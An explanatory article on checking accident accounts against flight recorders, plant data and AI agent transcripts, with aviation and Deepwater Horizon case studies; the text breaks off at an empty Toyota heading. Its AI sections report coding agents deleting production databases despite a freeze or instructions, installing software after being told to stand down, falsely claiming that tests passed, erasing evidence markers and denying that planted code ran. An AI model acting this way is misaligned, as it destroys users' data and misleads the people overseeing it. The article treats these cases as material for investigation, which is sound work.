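# Checking accounts of accidents against recorders, logs and replay, from aircraft to AI systems

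## What counts as corroborating an account of an accident?

Accident investigators try to establish how a harmful event happened, usually to prevent another one. They draw on two broad sources, what the people involved say and what machines recorded at the time. Investigators in aviation and heavy industry have long used both. The same approach now applies to software, because companies have begun giving AI systems real work, and these systems can both cause an accident and write a statement about it afterwards. A *self-account* is what a person or an AI system involved in an event says they did, and why. The investigator has to work out how far the records can test it.

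In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to clear out unused resources on its servers. The agent deletes the customer database. When the company demands an explanation, the agent writes that it ran the tests before deleting anything, that they passed, and that the user had approved the deletion.

These statements need different checks. To find out whether the agent ran the tests, an investigator checks whether the command to start them appears in a log that should contain it. To find out whether they passed, the investigator needs the test program's output and some way of telling which version of the code it tested. To confirm the approval, the investigator needs the user's message and some assurance that the user sent it. The message's wording also matters, since "go ahead" in reply to a question about file names does not authorise deleting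 a database.

Real cases come close to this one. In July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had built with it (Fortune, 2025). TechTarget quotes his complaint from earlier in the project that the agent was "lying about our unit test". After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data by hand. Outsiders cannot investigate much further because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events.

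A confession needs checking as much as an excuse does. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent confessed, writing to its user that "you never asked me to delete anything". But Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), which printed the confession, also reported that the agent had misread a command to "clean up unused resources". The two versions are hard to reconcile, and only the record of the session could show which is closer to the truth.

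### Recorders in aircraft, plants and cars

A *flight data recorder* (FDR) stores measured values such as altitude, airspeed and heading over time. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, newly built aircraft must monitor at least 88 such parameters, and the recorder holds 25 hours of data. A *cockpit voice recorder* (CVR) stores speech, radio traffic and background sound. Investigators can often use these sounds to work out engine speed or when the landing gear came down. US rules long required only the last two hours of sound. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises that to 25 hours for newly built aircraft.

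In a refinery or a power station, the nearest equivalent is the *control-system log*, which holds the time-stamped readings, alarms and commands stored by the computers that run the plant. Road vehicles carry an *event data recorder* (EDR), which keeps a few seconds of speed, pedal and restraint data around a crash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, set out in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) to extend the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, but has since delayed the change (NHTSA, 2026).

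### How a language-model agent works

The agent in the deletion case is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Sampling settings* control the draw. The lower the temperature, the more the draw favours the most likely tokens. The random seed fixes the results of the random draws, so the same model can answer the same request differently with a different seed.

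A model on its own only produces text. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The harness assembles the model's input, which starts with the *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer or the deploying company), followed by the user's request. If the model writes a *tool call*, which is text in an agreed format that names an outside program and what to pass to it, the harness runs that program and adds the result, the *tool output*, to the end of the text. The model continues from there. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, called their *chain of thought*. The *transcript* is the ordered record of the whole run.

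The deletion case might go as follows. The system prompt forbids changes to live data without permission, and the user asks for a clean-up. The model writes a call to the test program, and the harness runs it and returns the number of tests that passed. The model then writes a call to the database service, which deletes the data and returns a confirmation. When the company asks its question, the model writes its explanation token by token, as it wrote everything else.

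The model usually has no memory of the run beyond the transcript that the harness passes back to it, or whatever part of the transcript still fits into its input. Tool outputs differ as evidence from the model's own sentences because outside software produced them, but they also reach the transcript through the harness. The database server's own log, which does not pass through the harness, is a *receiving-side record*, meaning a record kept by the system the agent acted on rather than by the agent.

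### Odds and independence

People speak loosely of one piece of evidence "backing up" another. Bayes' rule makes the idea exact, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. If a witness would say the same thing whether or not the claim is true, the testimony has a ratio of 1, even if the witness is sincere.

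Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 10 that a pilot closed the throttles before touchdown. A witness would report closed throttles nine times in ten if the claim were true and three times in ten if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The recorder would show closed throttles practically always if the claim were true and one time in fifty if it were false, a ratio of 50. If both indicate closed throttles and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 150 and the odds become 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

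Now suppose that the witness had read the recorder data before speaking. The testimony then needs a different ratio, one that takes the recorder's reading as already given:

ratio for both = ratio for the recorder × ratio for the witness, given the recorder

Someone who has seen the readout will probably repeat it whether it is right or wrong, so the second factor drops from 3 to about 1. The combined ratio stays at about 50 and the odds reach only 5 to 1, or 83%. The remaining doubt is nearly three times as large as before, although the investigators' file holds the same two statements. (It is "about" 50 because a witness with a firm memory might have contradicted a faulty readout, and the fact that this one did not is worth a little.)

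*Corroboration* is support for a claim from evidence whose errors do not depend on the source of the claim. An AI agent that writes its report from its own transcript is much like a witness who has already seen the recorder readout. Its statement that the tests passed adds little to the tool output it paraphrases.

An error in the harness can also corrupt both the transcript and the agent's account. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), Dwyer describes asking a coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer challenged it, the agent insisted that he had written the message. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he suspected that the harness had labelled the model's own text as the user's. Readers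 had seen similar trouble with other interfaces and models, so the cause remains in dispute. But if he was right, the mislabelled transcript would match the agent's claim of approval without corroborating it. A record of what the user's own machine had sent would be much stronger evidence.

The experiments in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) had such an outside record. The researchers planted code under the name of an ordinary software module, so that an agent might load it by mistake, and running the code left a marker file behind. Some agents deleted or overwrote the marker, and some falsely denied in their final reports that the planted code had run, but independent file-system logs still held the evidence. The marker alone could also wrongly suggest that the code had run. In one trial, an agent saved its own report at the marker's location without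 having run the code.

The same arithmetic applies to missing entries. Suppose a command log never records a test run that didn't happen, but misses one real run in a hundred. An empty log then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 for the claim that the agent ran the tests, so it nearly refutes the claim. If the log misses half of all runs, the ratio is 0.5, and the investigator learns very little from an empty log.

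### Four kinds of claim

An account of an accident usually mixes four kinds of claim: what happened, in what order, what the actor perceived, and why it acted. Recorders test some of these claims far better than others.

Records are most useful for checking claims about what happened, and the check can even be mechanical. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any. In the same trials, agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done, and most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real work against the records of that work and found that 162 (37%) contained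 at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The two results are compatible, because a single overstatement is enough for a report to be counted among the 162, and an unsupported claim may still be true.

Much of the difficulty is that a true statement can still mislead the reader. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service, saw it initialise in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it "should start normally". The plugin hung at once. The log confirms that a test ran and passed. In the deletion case, "the tests passed" could likewise be true even if no test touched the database. Records can also be incomplete. Of 395 disputed claims that the study collected, 56 could not be classified because the records did not establish the state of the work. Aircraft records have gaps too, so the NTSB's *Install Crash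 Resistant Recorders* calls for cockpit video to help determine what crews did.

The order of events is the next easiest thing to corroborate, provided that the clocks agree. According to the NTSB, investigators use the time codes on air traffic control tapes to put local times on the events in a cockpit recording. Within a single agent run, the transcript shows the order, which can discredit a claim even when each part of it is true. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, found six unsupported final reports in one of its tasks. In four of these, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. One model reported that its finished program produced the required outputs, but the finished file differed from every version that the model had run. Likewise, in the deletion case, a test run could not have been a precaution if it came after the deletion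 or before a last change to the code.

Claims about what the actor perceived are harder to test. A flight data recorder can show that airspeed fell, but not that anyone noticed. The cockpit voice recorder helps when crews talk. The FAA says it captures, among other things, spoken intentions and the pilots' awareness of flight information. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft standing on the taxiway. The voice recorder had recorded over the event before the airline learned how serious it was, so investigators had no direct evidence of what the crew perceived or decided.

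A complete transcript of an AI agent's run is in one respect better than any cockpit recording, because it contains the exact text that went into the model. If that text included a ban on deletions, any claim that the agent was never told about the ban is false, but the ban's presence doesn't establish that it had any influence. Ezell and colleagues separate failures of observation, in which an agent does not detect an input or give it due attention, from failures of understanding, in which it misses what the input means for the task. They use these terms to describe visible behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind behind it. An agent's written remarks during the run can help distinguish the two kinds of failure, but its final report may omit those remarks. In the planted-module trials, agents expressed awareness of risk at some point in 46 of the 62 runs in which the code executed,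 but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem.

No recorder captures a reason directly. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe an agent in a university system that began installing a software tool after the lead researcher said "continué", which in his habitual mix of Spanish and English meant "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started the installation in the same turn, although six hours earlier it had acknowledged an explicit instruction to stand down. When the researcher stopped it, the agent said it had misread "continue". The logs establish the wording, the timing and the earlier instruction, but not whether the agent took the word for permission or would have found another pretext, given that it had recommended immediate installation that same day. Cuadros and Maiga accordingly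 build their timeline from logs, command history and messages, and treat the agent's later debrief as a retrospective self-report.

A stated reason often includes a claim about an event, which can be checked against a recording. For example, "I deleted the database because the user approved it" is false if a complete and independent record shows no approval before the deletion. If the record does show one, the explanation is possible but not confirmed. Fortune reported that Replit's agent said it had panicked in response to empty queries. A database log could show whether the queries came back empty, but not whether the agent panicked.

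## How do air accident investigators check testimony against flight recorders?

Air accident investigators first handle recordings and testimony separately. Laboratory specialists turn the recorders' contents into graphs and a transcript, while other investigators interview surviving crew and eyewitnesses. Investigators then compare the testimony with the recordings one claim at a time. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, sets the international rules. It requires the country in charge of an investigation to have the flight recorders read out without delay. For detailed procedures, investigators rely on national manuals such as the NTSB's two recorder handbooks.

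### Reading out the flight data

A cockpit voice recorder that still has power will record over the accident. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019), the investigator in charge therefore tries to have the recorder's circuit breaker pulled as soon as possible. Nobody may open the unit or play the recording at the crash site or at the airline. A recorder recovered from the sea travels to the laboratory in water so that it doesn't dry out. Before anyone listens, a specialist copies the whole recording without filters.

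The NTSB's *Flight Data Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2002) forbids downloads at the accident site. An airline or manufacturer that makes one anyway may lose its place in the investigation. The data are hard to read partly because the recorder's memory contains only a long string of binary digits. To extract speeds and switch positions, the specialist has to know which digits belong to each parameter, what range the parameter covers and which formula converts the stored number.

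A hypothetical recorder stores airspeed as a whole number from 0 to 4,095, covering a range of 0 to 512 knots. Each step is worth an eighth of a knot, so a stored value of 1,096 means 137 knots. Converting the same value with the table for an aircraft whose range is twice as wide would give 274 knots. An error that large would be obvious on a landing approach, but an altitude error of 200 feet is much easier to miss. The NTSB asks for the local air pressure and elevation at both the departure airfield and the accident site, which let the specialist check the recorded altitude against a known one.

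Early graphs of flight recorder data can be wrong, and the NTSB marks preliminary data as possibly unvalidated. Even for the final report, investigators validate only the parameters and periods that matter to the investigation. When a preliminary graph contradicts a pilot's account, there is reason to check both.

### What the sampling rate does to the order of events

A flight data recorder stores each parameter at fixed intervals. It might store acceleration eight times a second but a switch position only once. If a switch reads "off" in one sample and "on" in the next, investigators can't tell from the recorder exactly when it moved between the two.

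This limits what investigators can claim about order. Suppose event A first appears in the data at time a, in a parameter that the recorder samples every T_A seconds. Event B first appears at time b, in a parameter that it samples every T_B seconds. If d is the recorded difference, b − a, then

d − T_B < true time from A to B < d + T_A

Investigators can be sure that one event came before another only if the recorded gap between them is at least as long as the sampling interval for the later event. Suppose the recorder samples a warning light and a lever once a second each, and the data first show the light on at 10.0 seconds and the lever moved at 10.5 seconds. The lever could have moved at any time from half a second before the light came on to one and a half seconds after. A pilot who insists that he moved the lever first may therefore be right, even though the data show the light first.

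Sensors and electronics can also delay a value before it reaches the recorder, which adds to the timing uncertainty unless the specialist knows the delay. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for slow events such as a descent, but it matters a great deal when the dispute is over a second or two.

### Transcribing the cockpit recording

The NTSB usually has a group transcribe the voice recording. It must invite the aviation regulator to send a member, and the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the airline typically send one each. At least one member should be a pilot qualified or current on the aircraft type, and some members usually know the crew's voices. The accident crew is not allowed to take part.

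The group first listens to the whole recording without stopping. It then writes down words and sounds, with their times and sources, without interpreting them. The transcript describes an identifiable noise as a "sound similar to" something, such as a seat moving. The NTSB tells its staff to be careful with clicks and thumps. They should attribute a noise to a specific action only if listeners could recognise it out of context.

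That last rule keeps the evidence independent. Suppose the captain says he lowered the flaps, and the group labels a faint click "flap lever" because of what he said. The transcript would then seem to confirm his statement, even though the label was based on it.

The group transcribing a cockpit recording aims for consensus, and its members are allowed to listen only together. If they hear different words, the transcript may give both versions, although senior NTSB officials decide whether the final document includes them. One person's suggestion can change what another hears in a noisy recording, but the group can replay the passage, which nobody can do with a memory. The NTSB can also commission a separate study of the sound frequencies. Outsiders have to work from the transcript, because US law forbids the NTSB from releasing the audio.

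### Putting both recordings on one clock

Investigators need the voice and data recordings on a common time scale to find out what the aircraft was doing when a pilot said something. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, advises sending both recorders to the same laboratory because the two sets of data help validate each other and establish the timing.

Specialists look for events that both recorders captured. Radio transmissions are especially useful. When a pilot presses the transmit button, the data recorder stores a switch going from off to on, and the voice recorder picks up the transmission.

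Suppose a transmission starts at 212.4 seconds on the voice recording's clock. The data recorder, which checks the transmit button once a second, shows the button off at 999 seconds and on at 1,000. To convert voice time to data time, the specialist must add between 786.6 and 787.6 seconds. A second transmission starts at 345.9 seconds in the voice recording, and the data recorder shows the button off at 1,132 seconds and on at 1,133, so this correction must be between 786.1 and 787.1 seconds. The correction has to fall in both ranges, so it lies between 786.6 and 787.1 seconds, which narrows the range from a second to half a second. More transmissions usually narrow it further. If no single correction fits them all, one clock is probably running faster than the other, and the specialist has to correct for that too.

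Investigators can print the crew's words along the graphs of speed and altitude. The NTSB also matches flight data with radar data, which comes from outside the aircraft and so provides a check on its sensors.

### Should witnesses speak before they see the data?

A careless interviewer can easily damage a witness's memory. According to ICAO training slides, Australia's accident investigators use cognitive interviewing for all their interviews. The interviewer centres the conversation on the witness and guides their recall instead of working through a list of questions. The same slides include a warning that people mostly perceive what they are focused on, even if something else is in plain view. A pilot can therefore look at an instrument and honestly not remember its reading.

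Showing witnesses a graph or recording before they give their account may help them remember details, and it prevents pointless disputes about small timing errors. But when a pilot has already seen the readout, like the witness in the earlier throttle example, the pilot's agreement with it adds almost no evidence.

Police forces face the same choice when an officer writes up an incident that a body camera recorded. The camera may capture a hand movement that the officer never noticed. If the officer watches the video before writing the report, they may describe the movement as though it had influenced their decision to use force. The report would then match the video more closely but reflect less accurately what the officer perceived.

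Investigators can take two statements from a witness, the first from memory and the second commenting on the recorder data after the witness has seen it, and keep both with their dates. The first is better evidence of what the witness remembered unaided. The second can explain a discrepancy or correct a mistake.

The NTSB also keeps the crew's comments separate from the transcript of the voice recording. As a courtesy, it lets surviving crew members listen to the recording and review the transcript under supervision. Their comments may go into the accompanying factual report, but nobody may change the transcript in response to them. If a captain is certain that he said "flaps" where the group that transcribed the recording heard "gaps", readers can see both claims and who made each.

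### Bystanders and the missile theory of TWA 800

Bystanders are a hard test for any interview method, because they see an unexpected event from far away and usually for only a few seconds. There were hundreds of bystander accounts of the crash of TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Many people on the shore saw a streak of light in the sky, and some concluded that a missile had hit the aircraft. Mayer pointed out in *Witnesses*, a presentation of the NTSB's study, that these accounts were the first and only indication of a missile attack.

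The physical evidence pointed to an explosion in the centre wing fuel tank. Mayer's group worked out what each stage of the break-up would have looked like from a distance.

| Stage | What a distant witness would see |
|---|---|
| Intact aircraft | Visible, but not very noticeable |
| Fuel tank explodes | Probably nothing |
| Nose section breaks away | Probably nothing |
| Rest of the aircraft flies on, burning | A streak of light |
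| Outer wings fail | A fireball begins to form |
| Left wing separates | The fireball splits |
| Wreckage hits the water | The fireball drops below the horizon |

The FBI's documents covered 736 witnesses. Of these, 258 reported a streak of light and 599 reported a fireball. Of the fireball witnesses, 200 said it split in two. Mayer's group concluded that the streak may have been the burning aircraft after the explosion, and that the reports generally agreed with the calculated flight path.

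Fifty-six of the 258 streak witnesses (22%) gave accounts that fit badly, saying that the light rose from the surface or the horizon, or went straight up or nearly so. Mayer's possible explanations were that they had seen the burning aircraft after all, that the written summaries were poor, or that their memories were wrong. There was good reason to suspect their memories, since FBI agents had interviewed some people repeatedly or in groups, and had brought lists of questions and accompanying experts. Research links all of these practices to memory errors, because people build their memories partly from what others tell or ask them. But an investigator could explain away nearly any awkward account in this way, so the argument against a missile needed stronger support.

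Investigators split individual statements into parts and checked each one. A man at a bridge near the beach described a cheap firework that came off the beach four or five houses to the west and arched across the sky. He then saw an orange fireball disappear behind a particular house. Investigators used the houses to plot two directions on a map. The first pointed close to where the fuel tank had exploded, and the second close to where the wreckage had hit the water. The man was right about where in the sky the light was but probably wrong about where it had come from, because it is very hard to judge the distance of a light above a row of roofs.

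Investigators also used radar to check an account that seemed to describe a missile hitting TWA flight 800. A passenger in seat 5F of USAir flight 217 had seen an aircraft's blinking lights below him and, 15 to 20 seconds later, a light like a flare. A small explosion followed in the same area and grew into a large one. Investigators used radar to place both aircraft at the moment flight 800's fuel tank exploded, and found that the passenger could not have seen that explosion from his window. The explosion he saw must have come later in the break-up, so the flare-like light before it was not a missile on its way to flight 800.

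The third check used the witnesses' own movements to time what they saw. Two helicopter pilots near the coast saw a red streak for a second or two and then two explosions. The fireball took eight to ten seconds to fall to the sea. The co-pilot said that he had immediately reported a mid-air collision by radio and flown to the scene at full power. Mayer calculated that the helicopter had set off about 43 seconds after the fuel tank exploded. If the pilots did leave at once, they had seen the end of the break-up. If the streak was a missile that started the break-up, they must have waited around half a minute before leaving. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "immediately", but a professional crew is unlikely to be wrong about that by half a minute.

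The NTSB also tested what a missile would have looked like. In April 2000, observers up to 14 miles away watched missile launches at a Florida air base, in visibility at least as good as on the night of the crash. All of them saw a rapidly rising light. If a missile had hit flight 800, witnesses should have described a fast rising light, then a second, slower streak from the burning aircraft, and finally a fireball. The witnesses did not describe this sequence. The test observers presumably knew a launch was coming, so the result is a better guide to what a missile looks like than to how many people on a beach would notice one. But hundreds of people noticed something that evening, and if a missile had added a second moving light, many of them should have reported it.

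Witnesses can also disagree when nobody has suggested a theory to them. After American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, the NTSB counted 349 witness accounts. Eighteen per cent of the witnesses reported seeing the aircraft turn right and another 18% reported seeing it turn left, so a majority vote could not show which way it turned.

Unlike bystanders, pilots are close to the events, know the aircraft and can describe what they expected and intended, including which control they meant to use. But they may have been concentrating on one instrument while the trouble developed on another, and they have careers to protect. Their testimony is often most valuable for establishing what they believed, where the recorders are weakest.

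### Asiana 214: what the pilot thought the aircraft would do

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow, and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilots survived, so the NTSB could compare their testimony with a full set of recorder data.

The data clearly showed that the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change during the approach. The crew had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This combination put the automatic throttle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer moves the levers to control the speed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, well below the planned approach speed of 137, and the crew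 tried to abandon the landing only when they were below 100 feet.

None of this explained why a pilot with thousands of hours of experience had left the engines at idle. He said in his interviews that he had expected the automatic throttle to keep the speed up. He was new to the 777 and was flying with an instructor.

The pilot testified that the automatic throttle would maintain the speed, and that he believed this during the flight. The recorder data show that the throttle did not maintain the speed. They cannot refute his claim about what he believed, and they support it to some extent, since a pilot with that belief would leave the levers alone. But a pilot who wasn't watching his speed would also have left them alone, so the data do little to distinguish the two explanations.

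Other evidence made it more plausible that the pilot held this mistaken belief. In its 2014 final report, the NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these complicated interactions inadequately, so a pilot could easily have misunderstood them. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included both the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed. The two are compatible, because a pilot who trusts the automation to hold the speed has less reason to keep checking it.

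An investigator with only the data might have recommended just that crews watch their speed. The pilot's account also gave a reason to change the manuals and training.

### Air India 171: a denial on the recording

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, took off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed moments later. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Both pilots died, so the only testimony from the cockpit is what the voice recorder picked up.

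India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. According to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026), the aircraft reached 180 knots before the two switches that control the engines' fuel supply moved from "run" to "cutoff". They moved "one after another with a time gap of 01 sec", according to the preliminary report as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026). This happened about three seconds after take-off, and both switches were back in "run" some 10 to 14 seconds later. One engine began to recover. The other relit but had not recovered when the recording ended.

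On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The AAIB paraphrased this exchange, published no transcript and did not identify the speakers.

The denial is weak evidence about the cause, because a pilot would deny moving the switches if he hadn't touched them or had moved them without realising, and might well deny it if he had moved them on purpose. Hindustan Times suggested that the exchange makes an unintentional cutoff more likely, but the denial is too weak to support that. The question is somewhat more informative, because it shows that one pilot spoke of the cutoff as the other's act. It does not prove that the speaker was right, or even sincere.

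The one-second gap may also be imprecise. If the recorder sampled each switch once a second, the true gap could have been anywhere from zero to two seconds. Two deliberate movements would fit that range, and so might one quick sweep of a hand or sleeve if the locks that hold the switches in place were not working. The published wording doesn't give the sampling times, which would narrow the range.

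The data recorder stores an electrical signal, so a faulty circuit could also, in principle, produce a recorded change of position while the switch stayed where it was. A distinctive sound of the switches moving on the voice recording would be evidence against such a fault, but the NTSB's caution about unidentified clicks would apply here too.

Hindustan Times' *Fuel switches and the competing theories in Air India Dreamliner crash probe* (2026) described a group of Indian pilots, engineers and air force veterans who suspect an electrical failure. They rely partly on images showing that the ram air turbine, a small emergency generator that drops into the airstream after a major loss of electrical power, was already out when the aircraft was barely above the runway. But cutting the fuel to both engines would also stop their generators and deploy the turbine, so the theories can only be told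 apart by whether it deployed before or after the cutoff. Outside analysts estimate that it deployed four to eight seconds after take-off, which is after the recorded cutoff, as expected if the cutoff caused it. Their estimates are rough, and a precise time from the recorder would do much more to settle the dispute, but according to the newspaper the preliminary report doesn't give one.

The same group argues that the pilots' headset microphones had lost power before the exchange, which would explain why nobody could say who spoke. But in February 2026 the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* cited unnamed sources who claimed that cleaned-up cockpit audio had identified the captain as the pilot who moved the switches, and that he had almost certainly done so intentionally. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* reported that the sources also pointed out that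 the left engine, on the captain's side, had shut down first. The AAIB did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and the captain's family and Indian pilots' associations have criticised what they see as an attempt to blame him. Outsiders cannot check the claim without the audio analysis. The order in which the engines shut down is weak evidence, because either pilot could have reached both switches and moved the left one first.

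In 2018 the US regulator warned that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches could disengage. It suggested voluntary inspections, which Air India had not carried out before the crash. AVweb reported that the airline inspected its Boeing 787s and 737s after the crash and found no problems. In February 2026 Air India grounded another 787 because a fuel switch had slipped to "cutoff" when someone pushed it lightly, although tests found that the switch was working as designed.

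In late July the Indian government told parliament that tests had found no abnormality in a fuel switch's locking mechanism. IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) said the switch came from the crashed aircraft. But after the February grounding, the authorities had decided to send a switch from a 787 to the United States, and the reports leave some doubt about which switch the laboratory tested. If it came from the wreck, the result makes an accidental slip less likely. If it came from another aircraft, the result reveals much less about flight 171. In either case, the test could not show who, if anyone, moved a fuel switch on flight 171, or why.

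The government also said that the manufacturer was still examining the complete thrust control module in Seattle, and that the final report was in its last stages. India had not published a full report on the crash as of 3 August 2026, according to *Indien* (2026) on the German aviation site aero.de.

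## How are operators' accounts checked against plant and vehicle data?

Investigators of oil rig and car accidents compare testimony with data much as air accident investigators do, but they often have to rely on data that a company collected for another purpose. The aviation cases suggest a working rule of using data to establish actions and times, and testimony to learn what people believed and to find leads (things worth checking that the data alone would not have suggested). The rule is useful, but the investigations of an oil well blowout, of runaway cars and of a fatal self-driving test each show a limit to it.

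### Deepwater Horizon: a test that the crew misread

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded. Eleven men died and the rig sank. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reconstructs the evening from one surviving set of drilling data, witness testimony and interview notes.

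The crew had cemented the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out, and only a negative-pressure test could show whether the cement was holding. For this test they replaced heavy drilling mud in part of the well with lighter seawater, so that the pressure inside fell below the pressure outside. They then had to let fluid out until the gauge read zero, close the valve and watch. If the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, while rising pressure means something is leaking in.

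The crew could take pressure readings from the drill pipe or from the kill line, a narrower pipe that runs down to the wellhead. Both led into the same well, so the two readings should have agreed.

| Time | What the crew did | Drill-pipe pressure in the data (pounds per square inch, psi) | Fluid released, according to witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Released fluid from the drill pipe | Fell to 260, then rose to 1,262 | 23 to 25 barrels, though other accounts differ |
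| About 5:25 p.m. | Tightened a leaking seal and tried again | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 | 15 barrels |
| Shortly before 6 p.m. | Released fluid from the kill line | Fell to 0, then rose to 1,400 | 3 to 15 barrels |
| After 6:40 p.m. | Released fluid from the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Stayed at 1,400, with the kill line at 0 | Less than one barrel |

The crew took the last result as a pass and moved on. All the companies now agree that the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe meant the test had failed. It was roughly the pressure the oil reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well. The kill line probably read zero because it was blocked, perhaps by a thick fluid the crew had pumped in to keep the mud and seawater apart, or by a valve that somebody had closed by mistake.

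The data can't explain why experienced people accepted that reading, or show whether anyone had looked at the drill-pipe gauge. Survivors' accounts show that people on the rig did look at it and discussed the reading at length. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee, testified about the discussion, and BP's notes of interviews with its two managers on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, also describe it. According to these accounts, Jason Anderson, a supervisor employed by the rig's owner, Transocean, put the reading down to a "bladder effect". He thought that heavy mud above a closed rubber seal was pushing down on the seal and passing pressure into the well below. Every expert the commission's investigators consulted denied that such an effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure would have gone away once the crew released it.

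All three accounts of the bladder effect come from BP employees, and Transocean challenged them. Anderson and Dewey Revette, the driller who reportedly agreed with him, could not respond because both had died in the explosion. The investigators gave the accounts weight because they matched and nothing contradicted them. But BP had an interest in tracing the mistake to Transocean's crew, so three matching accounts from BP employees are weaker evidence than three from unconnected people. An email that Kaluza sent to BP's management after the blowout is better evidence. He was still defending the bladder effect even though it made him look bad, so he probably believed in it, but the email does not show who thought of it first.

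From testimony alone, investigators might have concluded that the cement had passed its test. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine told a BP engineer in Houston that the crew had resolved problems with the test. A week after the blowout, Kaluza still called the results "rock solid".

Testimony about the last hour was also unreliable. The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 p.m., and Joseph Keith, who monitored the well for the contractor Sperry Drilling, said he checked a camera and saw no flow. The data show that fluid kept coming out for about a minute after the pumps stopped, longer than was normal for that rig. Keith may well have been honest, since he could have taken the flow for the usual run-off, looked too briefly, or looked after the crew had redirected the fluid away from the camera. Over the next six minutes the drill-pipe pressure rose by about 250 psi with the pumps off, and apparently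 nobody noticed.

The crew did notice a later anomaly. They stopped the pumps again at 9:30, and the pressure rose by about 550 psi in five minutes, then jumped by another 600 or so at 9:38. David Young, the chief mate, heard Revette remark on a difference between two pressures. A crew member, Caleb Holloway, opened a valve on Revette's orders to release the pressure and then closed it again, which accounts for the second jump. Data establish an action only if a sensor measured it and the measurement survived, so the investigators needed people to tell them about the valve and to estimate the barrels of fluid. Those estimates, in the third row of the table, range from an unremarkable amount to an alarming one.

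The pressure readings survived because Sperry Drilling's system sent them ashore in real time until the first explosion, although nobody there seems to have been watching them for signs of a blowout. Transocean's system, Hitec, sent nothing ashore, and its data sank with the rig. The two systems shared many sensors, including the one for drill-pipe pressure, so the Hitec data would not have been an independent check on the 1,400 psi reading. But the data could have helped with the period after 9:10 p.m., when the crew began sending fluid from the well overboard, because the fluid then bypassed Sperry's flow meter and only Hitec's could still measure it.

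Anderson, Revette and the assistant driller, Stephen Curtis, were together in the drill shack at the time of the first explosion, and all three died. As a result, nobody knows which screens the drillers were watching, or whether they ever calculated if more fluid was leaving the well than they were pumping in. Vidrine and Kaluza survived but declined to speak to the commission's investigators, one because of his health and the other under his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

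### Toyota: drivers who were sure they had braked

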